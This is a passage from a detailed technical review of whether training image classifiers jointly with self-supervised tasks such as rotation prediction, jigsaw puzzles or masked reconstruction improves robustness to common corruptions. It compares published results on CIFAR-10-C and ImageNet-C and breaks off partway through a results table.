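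Each average covers 950,000 images (19 corruptions at five severities, applied to 10,000 photographs), so the number of test images is not a concern. It is less clear how much the result would change if someone trained both networks again. A difference of 4.6 points over so many corruptions seems large for chance alone, but the gains on individual corruptions could be much less stable.

In the experiment on adversarial attacks, Hendrycks and colleagues report 94.8% clean accuracy for ordinary training of the same architecture, compared with 94.7% here. If these were separate runs, clean accuracy varied little between them, which would make the 0.8-point gain harder to attribute to chance. But two numbers are weak evidence, and they don't show how much accuracy on corrupted images varies.

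The published result also covers only CIFAR-10. An online draft by Hendrycks and colleagues, dated October 2019, has a small table that includes CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but 100 classes. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rises only from 47.2% with ordinary training to 47.5% with rotation prediction. The table's CIFAR-10 figures match the published ones.

The table is disabled in the draft's source code, has a placeholder caption and does not appear in the published paper. The CIFAR-100 numbers may have been preliminary or wrong, so they shouldn't count as a finding. But if they were right, most of the benefit disappeared on a dataset of equally small photographs with more classes, which is a good reason to test on more than one dataset.

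### Is it just data augmentation?

One of the three NeurIPS 2019 reviewers of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues found the improvements unsurprising. The reviewer saw self-supervision as a form of "data augmentation" and argued that adding data points from outside the original dataset would improve performance anyway. The objection is reasonable, since every rotated copy is an extra image.

As a control, Hendrycks and colleagues retrained the ordinary network with photographs rotated by multiples of 90 degrees added to its training data, but without the rotation-prediction loss. Its average accuracy on corrupted images dropped from 72.3% to 63.7%, compared with 76.9% for the network that predicted rotations.

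The control rules out the simplest version of the objection, because adding rotated photographs to the training data does not produce the gain and in this case does considerable harm. The benefit must depend on the task the network performs on those photographs.

Training with rotation augmentation pushes the network to give the same answer for every orientation, because an upside-down ship still has the label "ship". Rotation prediction instead requires the features of upright and upside-down ships to differ, so that the rotation head can tell them apart. The augmented network also has to classify sideways and upside-down objects, which never appear in the test set, so it may lose accuracy on upright images.

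*Self-supervised Label Augmentation via Input Transformations* (2019) provides evidence for this explanation. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it compares ordinary rotation augmentation, a separate rotation task, and a single task that combines the class and rotation labels, so that "ship, upright" and "ship, upside down" are different answers. The paper finds that training a network to ignore rotation makes optimisation harder and reduces accuracy.

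This makes the 63.7% less informative than it appears. The control network may have done badly because the augmentation was a poor choice for upright photographs, in which case its result doesn't show that other augmentations would fail too. Hendrycks and colleagues also don't report the control network's clean accuracy. If it fell by a similar amount, the added rotations made the network worse at classification in general, and the drop had little to do with corruption.

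In the same comparison, *Self-supervised Label Augmentation via Input Transformations* reports that the separate rotation task also reduced accuracy on fully labelled datasets, and that only the combined labels avoided a loss. Hendrycks and colleagues instead saw a small gain in clean accuracy. One possible reason is a difference in which images the class head classifies. In Hendrycks and colleagues' loss, it classifies only upright photographs. A network that also has to classify the rotated copies would be doing rotation prediction and rotation augmentation at once, and the augmentation could reduce its accuracy. These results concern clean images and do not settle what happens under corruption.

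Two further controls would help isolate the cause. The simpler one is to train the ordinary network for four times as many steps, to check whether the extra computation explains any of the gain.

The other experiment would keep the rotation head and the turned copies but stop the rotation loss from changing the encoder. The network would still process the same 512 images at each step, and the rotation head would still train on the features, but the rotation loss would no longer push the encoder to include information about rotation in them. If accuracy on corrupted images fell back to about 72%, the rotation loss's effect on the encoder would be the likely cause of the gain. If it stayed near 77%, the cause would be something else about processing the turned copies. One possibility is batch normalisation, which rescales a network's activations using statistics from the whole batch, so turned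 copies can affect how the network processes the upright ones.

### Why rotation, and not something else?

The other two reviewers of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues asked whether rotation was special. One asked whether any self-supervised task would work, and whether rotating the images might produce "blurry" features that cope better with blur. Quarter turns move pixels without blending them, so the rotated images are no blurrier than the originals. The network could still learn smoother features for some other reason, but better handling of blur alone would not explain the results, since the largest gain was on Gaussian noise and accuracy also rose by 8.9 points on contrast changes.

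The remaining reviewer made the more serious criticism. Earlier research had found that pre-training could improve robustness, and this reviewer suspected that self-supervision might be another way of giving a network a useful bias. If so, other self-supervised tasks or an additional labelled task might work equally well. The reviewer asked for experiments on both possibilities and for more analysis of why predicting rotations should help.

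Hendrycks and colleagues suggest in the paper that telling rotations apart requires a network to model shape. After their reply to the reviews, this reviewer raised the score slightly but did not support publication. The reviewer still found the reason for the improvement unclear and thought the explanation needed a test with tasks other than rotation.

The area chair summarized the reviewers' main concern about the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues as its lack of theoretical justification. The chair still recommended that the conference accept it, reasoning that experimental results often come before theory and that these were interesting in their own right.

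That is a fair reason to publish a surprising result, but it doesn't answer the criticism about other tasks. The augmentation control doesn't answer it either, because it removes the auxiliary task without replacing it. Elsewhere in the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues also trained networks to predict whether a picture had moved sideways or vertically, but they used those tasks to detect unfamiliar images and report no corruption results for them. The 2019 experiments therefore cannot show whether the benefit comes from predicting rotations or from learning any second task.

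## Retests with other networks and larger images

Since Hendrycks and colleagues reported their gain, other researchers have trained classifiers jointly with a self-supervised task, mostly as a baseline for a different method. *Test-Time Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019), an early version of the paper that introduced test-time training, has the fullest results.

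They tested a jointly trained network with and without updates on test images to see whether the updates helped, and they also tested an ordinary classifier. Comparing the network without updates to the ordinary classifier amounts to a retest of the 2019 method, and their main claim did not depend on the result.

### Average results

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a ResNet-26. The ImageNet experiments used a ResNet-18, split after the third of its four groups of layers. In both networks, the rotation branch has the same design as the classification branch except for the number of outputs.

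Most of Sun and colleagues' networks use group normalisation instead of the more common batch normalisation. Group normalisation rescales a network's activations using statistics from each image rather than the whole batch. Test-time training uses batches that contain only copies of one image, which makes batch statistics unreliable. They also ran the CIFAR-10-C test with batch normalisation, but only at severity 5 and as a point of reference.

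The table shows error rates in percent. Each figure in the severity-5 columns is the plain average of the fifteen results in the paper's appendix.

| Test | Normalisation | Clean, ordinary | Clean, joint | Severity 5, ordinary | Severity 5, joint |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10-C | Group | 8.9 | 8.1 | 34.6 | 33.3 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Batch | 7.9 | 7.5 | 46.5 | 46.6 |
| ImageNet-C | Group | 31.1 | 30.9 | 86.6 | 85.6 |

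Joint training lowered the error by 1.3 points in the first test and made almost no difference in the second. On ImageNet-C it raised accuracy from 13.4% to 14.4%. These gains are much smaller than the 4.6-point gain from 2019.

Some of the gain on CIFAR-10-C has little to do with corruption, because with group normalisation the jointly trained network was also 0.8 points better on clean images. Corruption adds 25.7 points of error for the ordinary network and 25.2 for the jointly trained one, calculated by subtracting the clean error, as relative mCE does. Only about half a point of the improvement is therefore specific to corrupted images. At the milder severities of 1, 2 and 3, the gains are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 points, about the same as the gain on clean images. In the 2019 experiment, by contrast, the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy shrank by 3.8 points.

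On ImageNet the clean gain was only 0.2 points, so most of the improvement there does come from the corrupted images. However, on the three kinds of noise at severity 5, the ordinary ResNet-18 classified only 1.3% to 2.0% of the images correctly, and the jointly trained one 2.1% to 3.1%. The proportional gain is large, but neither network would be useful on such images.

*What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy under Varying Testing Environments?* also compares the clean accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks with and without a rotation head. Adding the head changed accuracy from 92.86% to 92.84% for a ResNet-26, from 94.65% to 94.75% for a DenseNet and from 92.31% to 92.51% for VGG-19. The paper states error margins of 0.10 to 0.20 points, so none of these changes stands out. The 0.8-point gains in the other two papers may depend on training details.

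### Gains and losses by corruption

The averages don't show the large differences between corruptions. The next table gives the reduction in error from joint training at severity 5, in points. A minus sign means the error rose.

| Corruption | CIFAR-10-C, batch norm. | CIFAR-10-C, group norm. | ImageNet-C, group norm. |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gaussian noise | −6.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Shot noise | −6.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
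| Impulse noise | −2.9 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Defocus blur | 3.2 | −0.5 | 1.2 |
| Frosted-glass blur | −0.8 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| Motion blur | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Zoom blur | 3.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Snow | 1.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Frost | −0.5 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Fog | −5.0 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Brightness | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Contrast | 10.6 | −0.3 | 1.3 |
| Elastic stretching | 3.1 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Pixelation | −1.2 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
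| JPEG compression | −0.2 | 1.1 | −0.5 |

With batch normalisation, joint training helped on seven corruptions and hurt on eight. Error rose from 63.9% to 70.7% on Gaussian noise but fell from 69.2% to 58.6% on low-contrast images. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so the average error barely changed even though the auxiliary task affected the network.

With group normalisation, the changes are smaller and mostly positive. Results improved on eleven corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and twelve in ImageNet-C. Pixelation showed the largest gain in both tests and accounts for more than a quarter of the total gain on ImageNet-C. Without it, the average gain there would be 0.8 points instead of 1.0.

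Sun and colleagues write that joint training "consistently improves over the baseline". That fairly describes the averages with group normalisation, but on CIFAR-10-C the jointly trained network did worse on motion blur at all five severities, by 0.1 to 2.2 points. Results improved in all three columns of the table only for brightness and elastic stretching.

### Normalisation has a larger effect

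Changing the normalisation reduced the error far more than adding the auxiliary task did. For the ordinary ResNet-26, moving from batch to group normalisation lowered the severity-5 error from 46.5% to 34.6%, a drop of 11.9 points and almost nine times the gain from joint training. Sun and colleagues also remark on this, as an observation unrelated to the main idea of their paper.

The change raised the error on clean images from 7.9% to 8.9%, and training needed about twice as many passes through the data. But the error fell for every corruption except brightness. It fell the most for contrast, from 69.2% to 25.0%.

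Lowering a photograph's contrast shrinks the differences between its pixels, which tends to shrink the numbers inside the network too. Group normalisation plausibly helps because it measures those numbers within the image and can scale them back up. At test time, batch normalisation normally uses averages stored from the training images, which no longer fit the smaller numbers. The experiments did not test this explanation.

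The benefits of the two changes may also overlap. Group normalisation helped most on contrast, defocus blur, zoom blur and motion blur. The rotation task improved results on all four corruptions in the batch-normalised network, but they were the only ones on which it made the group-normalised CIFAR-10 network slightly worse. Perhaps the rotation task partly compensates for a weakness that group normalisation removes more thoroughly. However, the losses are at most half a point, and four matches out of fifteen corruptions could be a coincidence.

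A comparison between two papers can easily measure the effect of normalisation instead of the auxiliary task. On these figures, a jointly trained network with group normalisation would have an error 13 points lower than an ordinary network with batch normalisation, but the rotation task would account for about one of those points.

### Why the result differs from 2019

The largest disagreement with the 2019 experiment is on Gaussian noise, where Hendrycks and colleagues reported an 11.6-point gain. The retest found a small gain with group normalisation and a clear loss with batch normalisation. The two experiments differ in several ways.

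| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network for CIFAR-10 | 40-2 Wide ResNet | ResNet-26, about a quarter of the size |
| Normalisation | Batch | Group, with one extra test using batch |
| Where the heads split | Just before the last linear layer | After the second of three groups of layers |
| Weight of the rotation loss | Probably 0.5 | 1 |
| Corruptions | 19 | 15 |
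| Severities | Average of all five | Each one separately (only severity 5 with batch normalisation) |

Severity cannot explain the difference for the group-normalised network. Its gains on Gaussian noise at severities 1 to 5 were 1.3, 0.7, 2.0, 1.4 and 1.1 points, an average of 1.3. On frosted-glass blur, the other corruption with a large gain in 2019, its average gain was 3.2 points, compared with 11.4 in 2019.

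The answer is less certain for the batch-normalised network, because results exist only for severity 5. The 2019 network could have lost accuracy on the strongest noise and still averaged a gain of 11.6 points, but a loss of 6.8 points at severity 5, like the ResNet-26's, would have required an average gain of about 16 points at the other four severities. That seems unlikely, since milder noise causes fewer errors to begin with. The two experiments gave similar results for contrast, where the 2019 network gained 8.9 points and the batch-normalised ResNet-26 gained 10.6.

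Network size, the position of the split and the training settings remain possible reasons. Sun and colleagues say that splitting after the second group of layers, rather than right before the last layer, consistently improved results by about 0.5 to 1 point. If this applies to their fixed network as well as the one they update at test time, a late split would have removed a good part of their 1.3-point gain. That would make the 2019 result harder to explain, because that network was split as late as possible and gained more than three times as much.

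These experiments can't show which difference matters most, because several changed at once. A more useful test would start from the 2019 network and change one thing at a time, with an ordinary network for comparison at every step.

### Two figures for the same method

Sun and colleagues added a direct comparison with the 2019 method after a reviewer asked for one. They report an average error of 22.8% for their own jointly trained network, over fifteen corruptions and five severities, and 28.6% for the 2019 network, citing the bar chart in the 2019 paper for the latter.

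The 22.8% matches the results in their appendix, but the 28.6% conflicts with the 2019 paper, which reports an average accuracy of 76.9%, or an error of 23.1%.

The choice of corruptions cannot by itself explain the gap, although Hendrycks and colleagues averaged over nineteen and the comparison uses fifteen. A network that averaged 28.6% error on the fifteen and 23.1% on all nineteen would have to average about 2.5% on the other four. The 2019 network misclassified 4.5% of clean images, and it would be very strange if blurred and spattered images were easier. Sun and colleagues do not explain the 28.6%.

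The conclusion depends heavily on which error figure is used for the rotation-trained network. At 28.6%, it would do worse than the ordinary network from the same 2019 experiment, which had an error of 27.7%, and almost six points worse than the smaller ResNet-26. At 23.1%, it would trail ResNet-26 by 0.3 points, and even that gap is uncertain because the sets of corruptions differ.

Sun and colleagues credit group normalisation and the earlier split for their network beating one four times its size. Their tables separately support the benefit of group normalisation, but this comparison is weak evidence for it unless the 28.6% is correct. The smaller network does degrade less on corrupted images, which add 14.7 points to its clean error of 8.1%, compared with 18.6 points for the 2019 network.

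### New photographs and video frames

Sun and colleagues also tested shifts that were not simulated. On the 2,000 new photographs of CIFAR-10.1, joint training lowered the error from 17.4% to 16.7%, or 14 fewer mistakes. This gain is about the same as the 0.8-point gain on the original test set. With or without joint training, the error rate was roughly twice as high on the new photographs as on the original test set, so joint training did little to reduce the effect of the shift.

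The second test, VID-Robust, uses frames from 1,109 short video clips and covers 30 kinds of object. Networks trained on ImageNet's still photographs tend to do poorly on such frames. The jointly trained ResNet-18 classified 63.5% of the frames correctly, compared with 62.7% for the ordinary one, a difference of about nine frames.

A third test used the seven classes that the videos share with CIFAR-10, with the frames shrunk to CIFAR-10's image size. Accuracy rose from 41.4% to 42.4%. It improved for airplanes, birds, dogs and horses and stayed the same for the other three classes.

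All three results are in the same direction, which is mildly encouraging. But the sets are small enough that chance could affect the results, and two of the tests are not independent because they use the same pair of CIFAR-10 networks. The results are consistent with a network that has become slightly better at classification in general.

### A later baseline with a different task

*MT3* (Bartler, Bühler and colleagues, 2021) introduced another method that updates a network at test time, and also trained a fixed joint network for comparison. It used a ResNet-26 with group normalisation, but replaced rotation prediction with a task called BYOL (Bootstrap Your Own Latent). BYOL uses two altered versions of a photograph and trains the network so that its description of one matches the description of the other by a second, slowly changing copy of the network.

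The gains look impressive. The table shows the average accuracy at severity 5 in percent, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Test | Ordinary training | Joint training with BYOL |
|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10-C | 64.3 ± 0.42 | 74.0 ± 0.77 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 32.8 ± 0.49 | 39.4 ± 0.42 |

However, in addition to the extra task, the joint network was trained on images with random blurring, brightness changes and added Gaussian noise, none of which the ordinary network received. The noise was weak, with a standard deviation at most a fifth of the severity-5 level if its scale matches the benchmark's. But training on weak noise may still make a network more robust to strong noise, and the benchmark's rules prohibit Gaussian noise in training.

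The results by corruption also suggest that these additions produced much of the gain. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy rose by 21.8 points on Gaussian noise, 20.0 on shot noise, 16.6 on defocus blur and 14.2 on zoom blur. It rose by only 0.3 points on elastic stretching and fell slightly on fog and motion blur. Bartler and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger augmentation may explain their lead over the rotation-trained network of Sun and colleagues, and advise caution about the corruptions that overlap with the augmentation.

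The two networks also had different settings for weight decay, which discourages large weights during training. To isolate the effect of BYOL, someone would have to train the ordinary network with the same noise, blur and brightness changes. Until then, neither the 9.7-point gain on CIFAR-10-C nor the 6.6-point gain on CIFAR-100-C can count as evidence for joint training. The CIFAR-100-C gain would otherwise be valuable, because the only other CIFAR-100 result for corrupted images is the 0.3-point gain in the disabled table of the 2019 draft.

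In *TTT++* (2021), Liu, Kothari and colleagues also replaced rotation prediction in joint training. They used a contrastive task, which trains the network to give similar features to two views of the same photograph and different features to other photographs. They argued for the change based on accuracy after the network has updated itself on test images, which does not show how much a fixed network would gain.

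### How much two training runs differ

Bartler and colleagues measured how much the results vary between runs of the same recipe, which was not done in the earlier experiments. For their ordinary network on CIFAR-10-C, the standard deviation of the average accuracy was 0.42 points. It was often much larger for single corruptions: 3.2 points for Gaussian noise, 4.3 for impulse noise and 6.4 for contrast.

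These figures give a rough estimate of how much the retest results could vary by chance. If two networks' scores vary independently by the same amount, the standard deviation of their difference is about 1.4 times that of either score, which gives 0.6 points for the average, 4.5 for Gaussian noise and 9.1 for contrast. The 1.3-point average gain with group normalisation is about twice the standard deviation, so it is probably real. The largest changes with batch normalisation, a 6.8-point loss on Gaussian noise and a 10.6-point gain on contrast, could be due to chance.

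This figure is crude because three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely, and a batch-normalised network may vary more or less than a group-normalised one. It is therefore of little use for judging the individual gains in 2019, which are also averages over five severities. Still, the 4.6-point average gain from 2019 is so much larger than 0.6 that luck in a single pair of runs is unlikely to explain all of it.

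Small differences in the training recipe can change accuracy as much as repeating a run can. The ordinary ResNet-26 networks in the two papers both use group normalisation and have similar average accuracies at severity 5, 65.4% for Sun and colleagues and 64.3% for Bartler and colleagues. But Sun and colleagues' network classified 75.0% of low-contrast images correctly, compared with 54.0% for Bartler and colleagues' network. On pixelated images, Sun and colleagues' network scored 44.2% and Bartler and colleagues' scored 60.1%. Neither network had an auxiliary task, and these differences are several times larger than any change that rotation prediction made to a group-normalised network.

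## Which auxiliary tasks help

The 2019 experiments left open whether another self-supervised task would have worked as well as rotation. Answering this directly would require training the same network on the same source images several times, changing only the auxiliary task, and testing each version on corrupted images. Most research on other tasks studies related problems, such as changes in image style. It offers reasons to prefer some tasks over others, but includes few measurements on corrupted images.

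### How each task makes its labels

| Task | What the program does | What the network predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Turns the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees | The angle |
| Vertical flip | Flips some images upside down | Whether the image was flipped |
| Patch location | Cuts out one piece of the image | Where the piece came from |
| Jigsaw | Cuts the image into tiles and shuffles them | Which shuffle was used |
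| Colourisation | Removes the colour | The missing colours |
| Denoising | Adds noise | The original image |
| Masked reconstruction | Hides most of the image | The hidden pixels |
| Contrastive matching | Makes two altered views of each photograph | Which views belong together |

Sun, Tzeng and colleagues used only vertical flips for flip prediction, because a classifier should treat a dog facing left the same as a dog facing right. If training also flips images horizontally at random, vertical flips produce the same range of pictures as 180-degree turns, so flip prediction is equivalent to rotation prediction with two angles instead of four.

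The patch-location task depends on the size of the image. For small images, the program cuts out one quadrant and the network predicts which of the four it is. For large street scenes, the program cuts out a 400-pixel square at a random position and the network predicts its two coordinates, with a squared-error loss.

A jigsaw of nine tiles has 362,880 possible orders, which is too many to use as classes. Carlucci and colleagues chose 30 orders, including the correct one, that differ from each other in as many positions as possible. They reassemble the tiles into an image of the original size, so an ordinary network can process it. They train the object-classification head only on unshuffled images.

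Colourisation, denoising and masked reconstruction require the network to predict pixels instead of choosing from a short list of answers. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues) describes the usual procedure for masked reconstruction. This method divides the image into patches and hides about 75% of them, for example 147 of 196. An encoder processes the visible patches, a smaller decoder predicts the hidden ones, and the loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted and original pixels.

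Rotation prediction requires the network to preserve information about how an image was altered, while contrastive matching trains it to ignore the alterations that distinguish two views of the same photograph. The alterations used to create these views can also overlap with the test corruptions, as they did in the joint training with BYOL.

### A rule for choosing a task

Sun, Tzeng and colleagues proposed that, in domain adaptation, solving the auxiliary task should not require information about irrelevant differences between source and target images. In their example, the target set is the source set with every pixel darkened, as at dusk. Darkening a photograph doesn't change which way up it is, whether it was flipped, or where a patch came from, so a network can learn to predict these on both sets without encoding the difference in brightness. Predicting pixels, however, requires information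 about their brightness, which may keep the features of the two sets separate.

In one study, colourisation and denoising did little better than training on source images alone, and sometimes did worse. The other tasks did much better. When a network learned from labelled CIFAR-10 images and was tested on STL-10, a similar set of photographs, rotation prediction raised its accuracy from 75.6% to 81.2%. With the datasets swapped, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 65.6%. Adding flip and location prediction raised these figures further, to 82.1% and 74.0%.

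However, these networks also trained on unlabelled target images, which made up half of every batch for the auxiliary tasks. Sun, Tzeng and colleagues report that running the tasks only on target images barely improved on source-only training, even on their easiest benchmark. The benefit apparently came from learning the same task on both source and target images. Source-only training has no target images to align with the source images, so the main argument for the rule no longer applies.

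The rule could still be useful for source-only training. None of the fifteen standard corruptions changes the correct rotation label, so a network might learn to detect orientation from features that survive noise or fog. But nothing in the training data favors those features over fragile ones. The rule is therefore a hypothesis in this setting and needs to be tested separately.

Denoising is a plausible exception to the rule. The rule counts against it because noise is one of the differences between clean and corrupted images, but a network that has learned to separate noise from the underlying picture might classify noisy images better. This would be difficult to test fairly, because denoising uses noisy images in training and could easily overlap with the benchmark's noise corruptions.

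The case against reconstruction is not settled even when target images are available. Sun, Tzeng and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier method, which trained a denoising network on target images only, improved on source-only training. Two of them, Yu Sun and Alexei Efros, later worked on *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, which uses reconstruction instead of rotation to update a network on each test image. Whether a task is suitable depends partly on how the network uses it. A network that adapts to one image at a time doesn't need to make two sets of images look alike, so information about that image's brightness or noise may be useful.

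### When rotation prediction is too easy or too hard

Rotation prediction works best when a network has to recognise an object to tell which way up it is. Gandelsman and colleagues point out that photographs taken from above, such as many pictures of frogs and lizards, look equally natural at every angle. On these photographs, guessing among the four rotations gives a loss of −log 0.25, or 1.39, and a network can reduce it only by memorising the answer for each training photograph, which doesn't help it recognise the animals.

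One experiment used the five ImageNet classes for which turning the validation photographs by 90 degrees made the least difference to an ordinary ResNet-18, excluding classes with accuracy below 60%. On corrupted images from these classes, updating a network at test time with rotation prediction reduced the number of correct classifications, while updating it with masked reconstruction increased the number. This suggests that joint training with rotation prediction would also help these classes less, but the experiment didn't test a network that stays fixed at test time.

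Other photographs make the task too easy. In many outdoor scenes, a network can find the horizon and ignore everything else. Sun, Wang and colleagues found another shortcut when they investigated why test-time training had not improved accuracy on airplanes in video frames. Most of the airplane frames they inspected had black margins on two sides, which reveal part of the answer. Some also showed an airplane against empty sky, where even people often can't tell which way is up.

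The fixed jointly trained network improved on these airplanes, from 67.9% to 70.2%. It had learned rotation prediction from CIFAR-10 photographs, so the margins in the video frames could not have affected its training. For a source-only method, only shortcuts in the training images matter.

In SVHN, a collection of digits photographed on houses, neighbouring digits are often visible at the sides of the image. The classifier has to identify the digit in the centre, but Sun, Tzeng and colleagues found that the rotation head could predict rotation from the edges instead. When they trained on labelled house numbers and tested on handwritten digits, adding rotation prediction lowered accuracy from 92.2% to 85.8%. In the opposite direction it raised accuracy from 30.5% to 61.3%, but they count both as failures because other methods did better.

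Changing the task does not always remove the problem. Sun, Tzeng and colleagues left out the patch location task for digits because a network could identify the quadrant by checking which corners contained a white stroke. They advise using knowledge of the application to judge whether a task suits it.

The selection rule also implies that rotation is a poor choice when the new images are rotated, for example by a camera mounted on its side. Rotation prediction makes the features depend on orientation, so a sideways object could produce features that the class head was not trained on. This is a deduction from the rule, not an experimental result. ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C would not reveal the weakness because none of their corruptions rotates the whole image.

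### Jigsaws and changes of style

The jigsaw experiments are the most developed test of a different task that keeps the network fixed and uses no target images. Carlucci and colleagues used three benchmarks. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, Office-Home has 65 classes in four image styles, and VLCS combines four collections of ordinary photographs. For each benchmark, they trained the network on three of the four sets and tested it on the fourth.

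The networks started from weights learned on labelled ImageNet photographs. The plain baseline had the same training, but without the jigsaw task. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the four possible test sets and three runs.

| Benchmark | Network | Plain | With jigsaw | Change |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PACS | AlexNet | 71.52 | 73.38 | +1.86 |
| PACS | ResNet-18 | 79.05 | 80.51 | +1.46 |
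| VLCS | AlexNet | 72.66 | 73.19 | +0.53 |
| Office-Home | ResNet-18 | 60.51 | 61.20 | +0.69 |

All four averages improved, but most of the gain on PACS came from sketches. With AlexNet, accuracy rose by 5.2 points on sketches and fell by 1.0 on photographs. This fits Carlucci and colleagues' argument that the jigsaw task teaches a network how an object's parts fit together, which a sketch preserves even without colour and texture.

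Noise and blur are a different problem because they damage an image's detail but leave its style unchanged. VLCS is probably the closest of the three datasets to common corruptions, since its photographs differ mainly in camera, lighting and viewpoint, and the gain on it was only half a point. The experiments don't include any of the standard corruptions, so even the larger gains on PACS are little evidence of robustness to them.

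Carlucci and colleagues also compared solving jigsaw puzzles with predicting rotation on PACS, using the same AlexNet-based network. Rotation prediction raised average accuracy from 71.52% to 72.13%, about a third of the gain from jigsaw puzzles. They attribute its weaker result to cartoons and sketches, which often show objects in odd orientations.

The results for each style support this explanation. The two tasks were almost equal on paintings, and the jigsaw task was ahead by 1.9 points on cartoons and 4.1 on sketches. On photographs, rotation prediction matched the plain baseline and was 1.0 point better than the jigsaw task. The overall ranking is therefore not a reason to prefer the jigsaw task for corrupted photographs.

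The jigsaw task does not seem to depend on a precise setting. When Carlucci and colleagues varied the number of tile orders between 5 and 1,000, average accuracy varied by about 1.5 points, and almost every version still beat the plain baseline. The mix of shuffled and unshuffled images mattered more. When they trained only on shuffled images, the class head had so few usable examples that accuracy fell below 20%. When they used only unshuffled images, the task taught the network nothing because the jigsaw answer was always the same.

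They also tried training on a single source, which is closer to the setting of the 2019 rotation experiment. The network learned from 10,000 handwritten digits and was tested on coloured digits and house numbers. It did almost as well on the coloured digits as a defence based on adversarially altered images, and clearly better on the house numbers. But the comparison didn't include the same network trained without the jigsaw task, so it doesn't show how much that task contributed.

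### Do the gains survive a stronger baseline?

The plain baseline needs close attention because its accuracy varies widely between papers. Carlucci and colleagues list five average accuracies, from 65.27% to 71.52%, for AlexNet-based networks trained on PACS without any special method. That 6.25-point spread is more than three times the gain from the jigsaw task.

In *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines*, Cappio Borlino, D'Innocente and Tommasi (2021) added rotation prediction to their baseline and to a version improved with style transfer, which redraws a training image in the style of another while keeping its content. The styles came only from the source images. The table again shows average accuracy in percent over three runs.

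| Benchmark and network | Training images | Plain | With rotation | Change |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PACS, AlexNet | Usual | 71.80 | 72.39 | +0.59 |
| PACS, ResNet-18 | Usual | 78.50 | 80.64 | +2.14 |
| VLCS, AlexNet | Usual | 72.49 | 72.00 | −0.49 |
| Office-Home, ResNet-18 | Usual | 63.33 | 62.61 | −0.72 |
| PACS, AlexNet | With style transfer | 77.31 | 77.59 | +0.28 |
| PACS, ResNet-18 | With style transfer | 84.32 | 83.75 | −0.57 |
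| Office-Home, ResNet-18 | With style transfer | 64.75 | 63.85 | −0.90 |

With the usual training images, rotation prediction helped on PACS but slightly reduced accuracy on the other two benchmarks. Style transfer improved the plain ResNet-18 on PACS by 5.8 points, and adding rotation prediction then slightly reduced accuracy. The table gives no spread between runs, so the changes of less than a point could be due to chance, but rotation prediction's only large gain disappeared once the training images covered more styles.

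This comparison did not include jigsaws, so it does not directly overturn the earlier result. Cappio Borlino and colleagues found a similar pattern on PACS, where three unrelated methods also lost their advantage over the plain baseline when the methods and the baseline all used style transfer. These methods and style transfer may compensate for the same weakness, so combining them adds little. If the same holds for corruptions, an auxiliary task would add less to a network that already trains with strong augmentation.

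How the auxiliary task connects to the network may matter as well. In *Learning to Generalize One Sample at a Time with Self-Supervision*, D'Innocente, Bucci and colleagues (2019) put the jigsaw task in a separate block after the main network's feature layers. They add the block's features to the main features before classification, but the jigsaw loss updates only the block. They report that this works better than sharing the encoder directly. If so, useful information can reach the classifier without the auxiliary loss altering the encoder, although the extra block also makes the network larger.

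### Labels and masked reconstruction together

Gandelsman and colleagues tested masked reconstruction on ImageNet-C. They started with a large vision transformer pretrained to reconstruct hidden patches of ImageNet photographs, then trained it to classify in three ways. Fine-tuning trained the whole network on labels alone. Probing froze the encoder and trained a second, smaller transformer on top of it. Joint training trained the whole network on the sum of the classification and reconstruction losses.

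The table shows accuracy at severity 5, before any test-time update. Each average is the plain mean over the corruptions in that group.

| Corruptions | Joint training (%) | Fine-tuning (%) | Frozen encoder (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All fifteen | 26.9 | 34.4 | 32.1 |
| Three kinds of noise | 6.2 | 23.2 | 17.9 |
| Other twelve | 32.0 | 37.3 | 35.6 |

Joint training had the lowest average, 7.5 points behind fine-tuning. Noise accounts for nearly half of that gap. Joint training did best on only one corruption, elastic stretching, where it reached 39.9% compared with 32.4% for fine-tuning.

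All three networks were pre-trained on reconstruction, and in this experiment, continuing with both losses afterwards was worse than switching to labels alone. No network was trained only on labels from the start, so the result doesn't show that reconstruction makes a classifier less robust than ordinary training would.

The joint network was also less accurate on clean ImageNet photographs than the networks with a frozen encoder, so it may perform poorly on corrupted images partly because it is a weaker classifier in general. Gandelsman and colleagues say this was the best result they could achieve, but they do not rule out a more reliable recipe.

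Liang, Li and Marculescu (2022), in *SupMAE*, used a different one. They hid 75% of each image's patches and used the visible quarter for both tasks, so the network had to classify the object from the same limited information it used for reconstruction. Their combined loss was

$$L = L_{\text{rec}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{cls}},$$

where L_rec is the reconstruction loss and L_cls is the classification loss. The small weight partly compensates for a difference in scale. A network that guesses evenly among ImageNet's 1,000 classes has a classification loss of log 1,000, or 6.9, which contributes only 0.069 to the total. The reconstruction loss starts at about 1 if the network predicts only the average value of each normalised patch. Gandelsman and colleagues added the two losses without such a weight, which might explain some of the difference between the results.

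After joint pre-training, Liang and colleagues removed the decoder and fine-tuned the network on complete images using only labels. This differs from strict joint training because the last stage has no auxiliary task. They compared the resulting network with MAE, which has the same design but was pre-trained only on reconstruction, and with DeiT, which learned only from labels.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C mCE (%) |
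|---|---:|---:|
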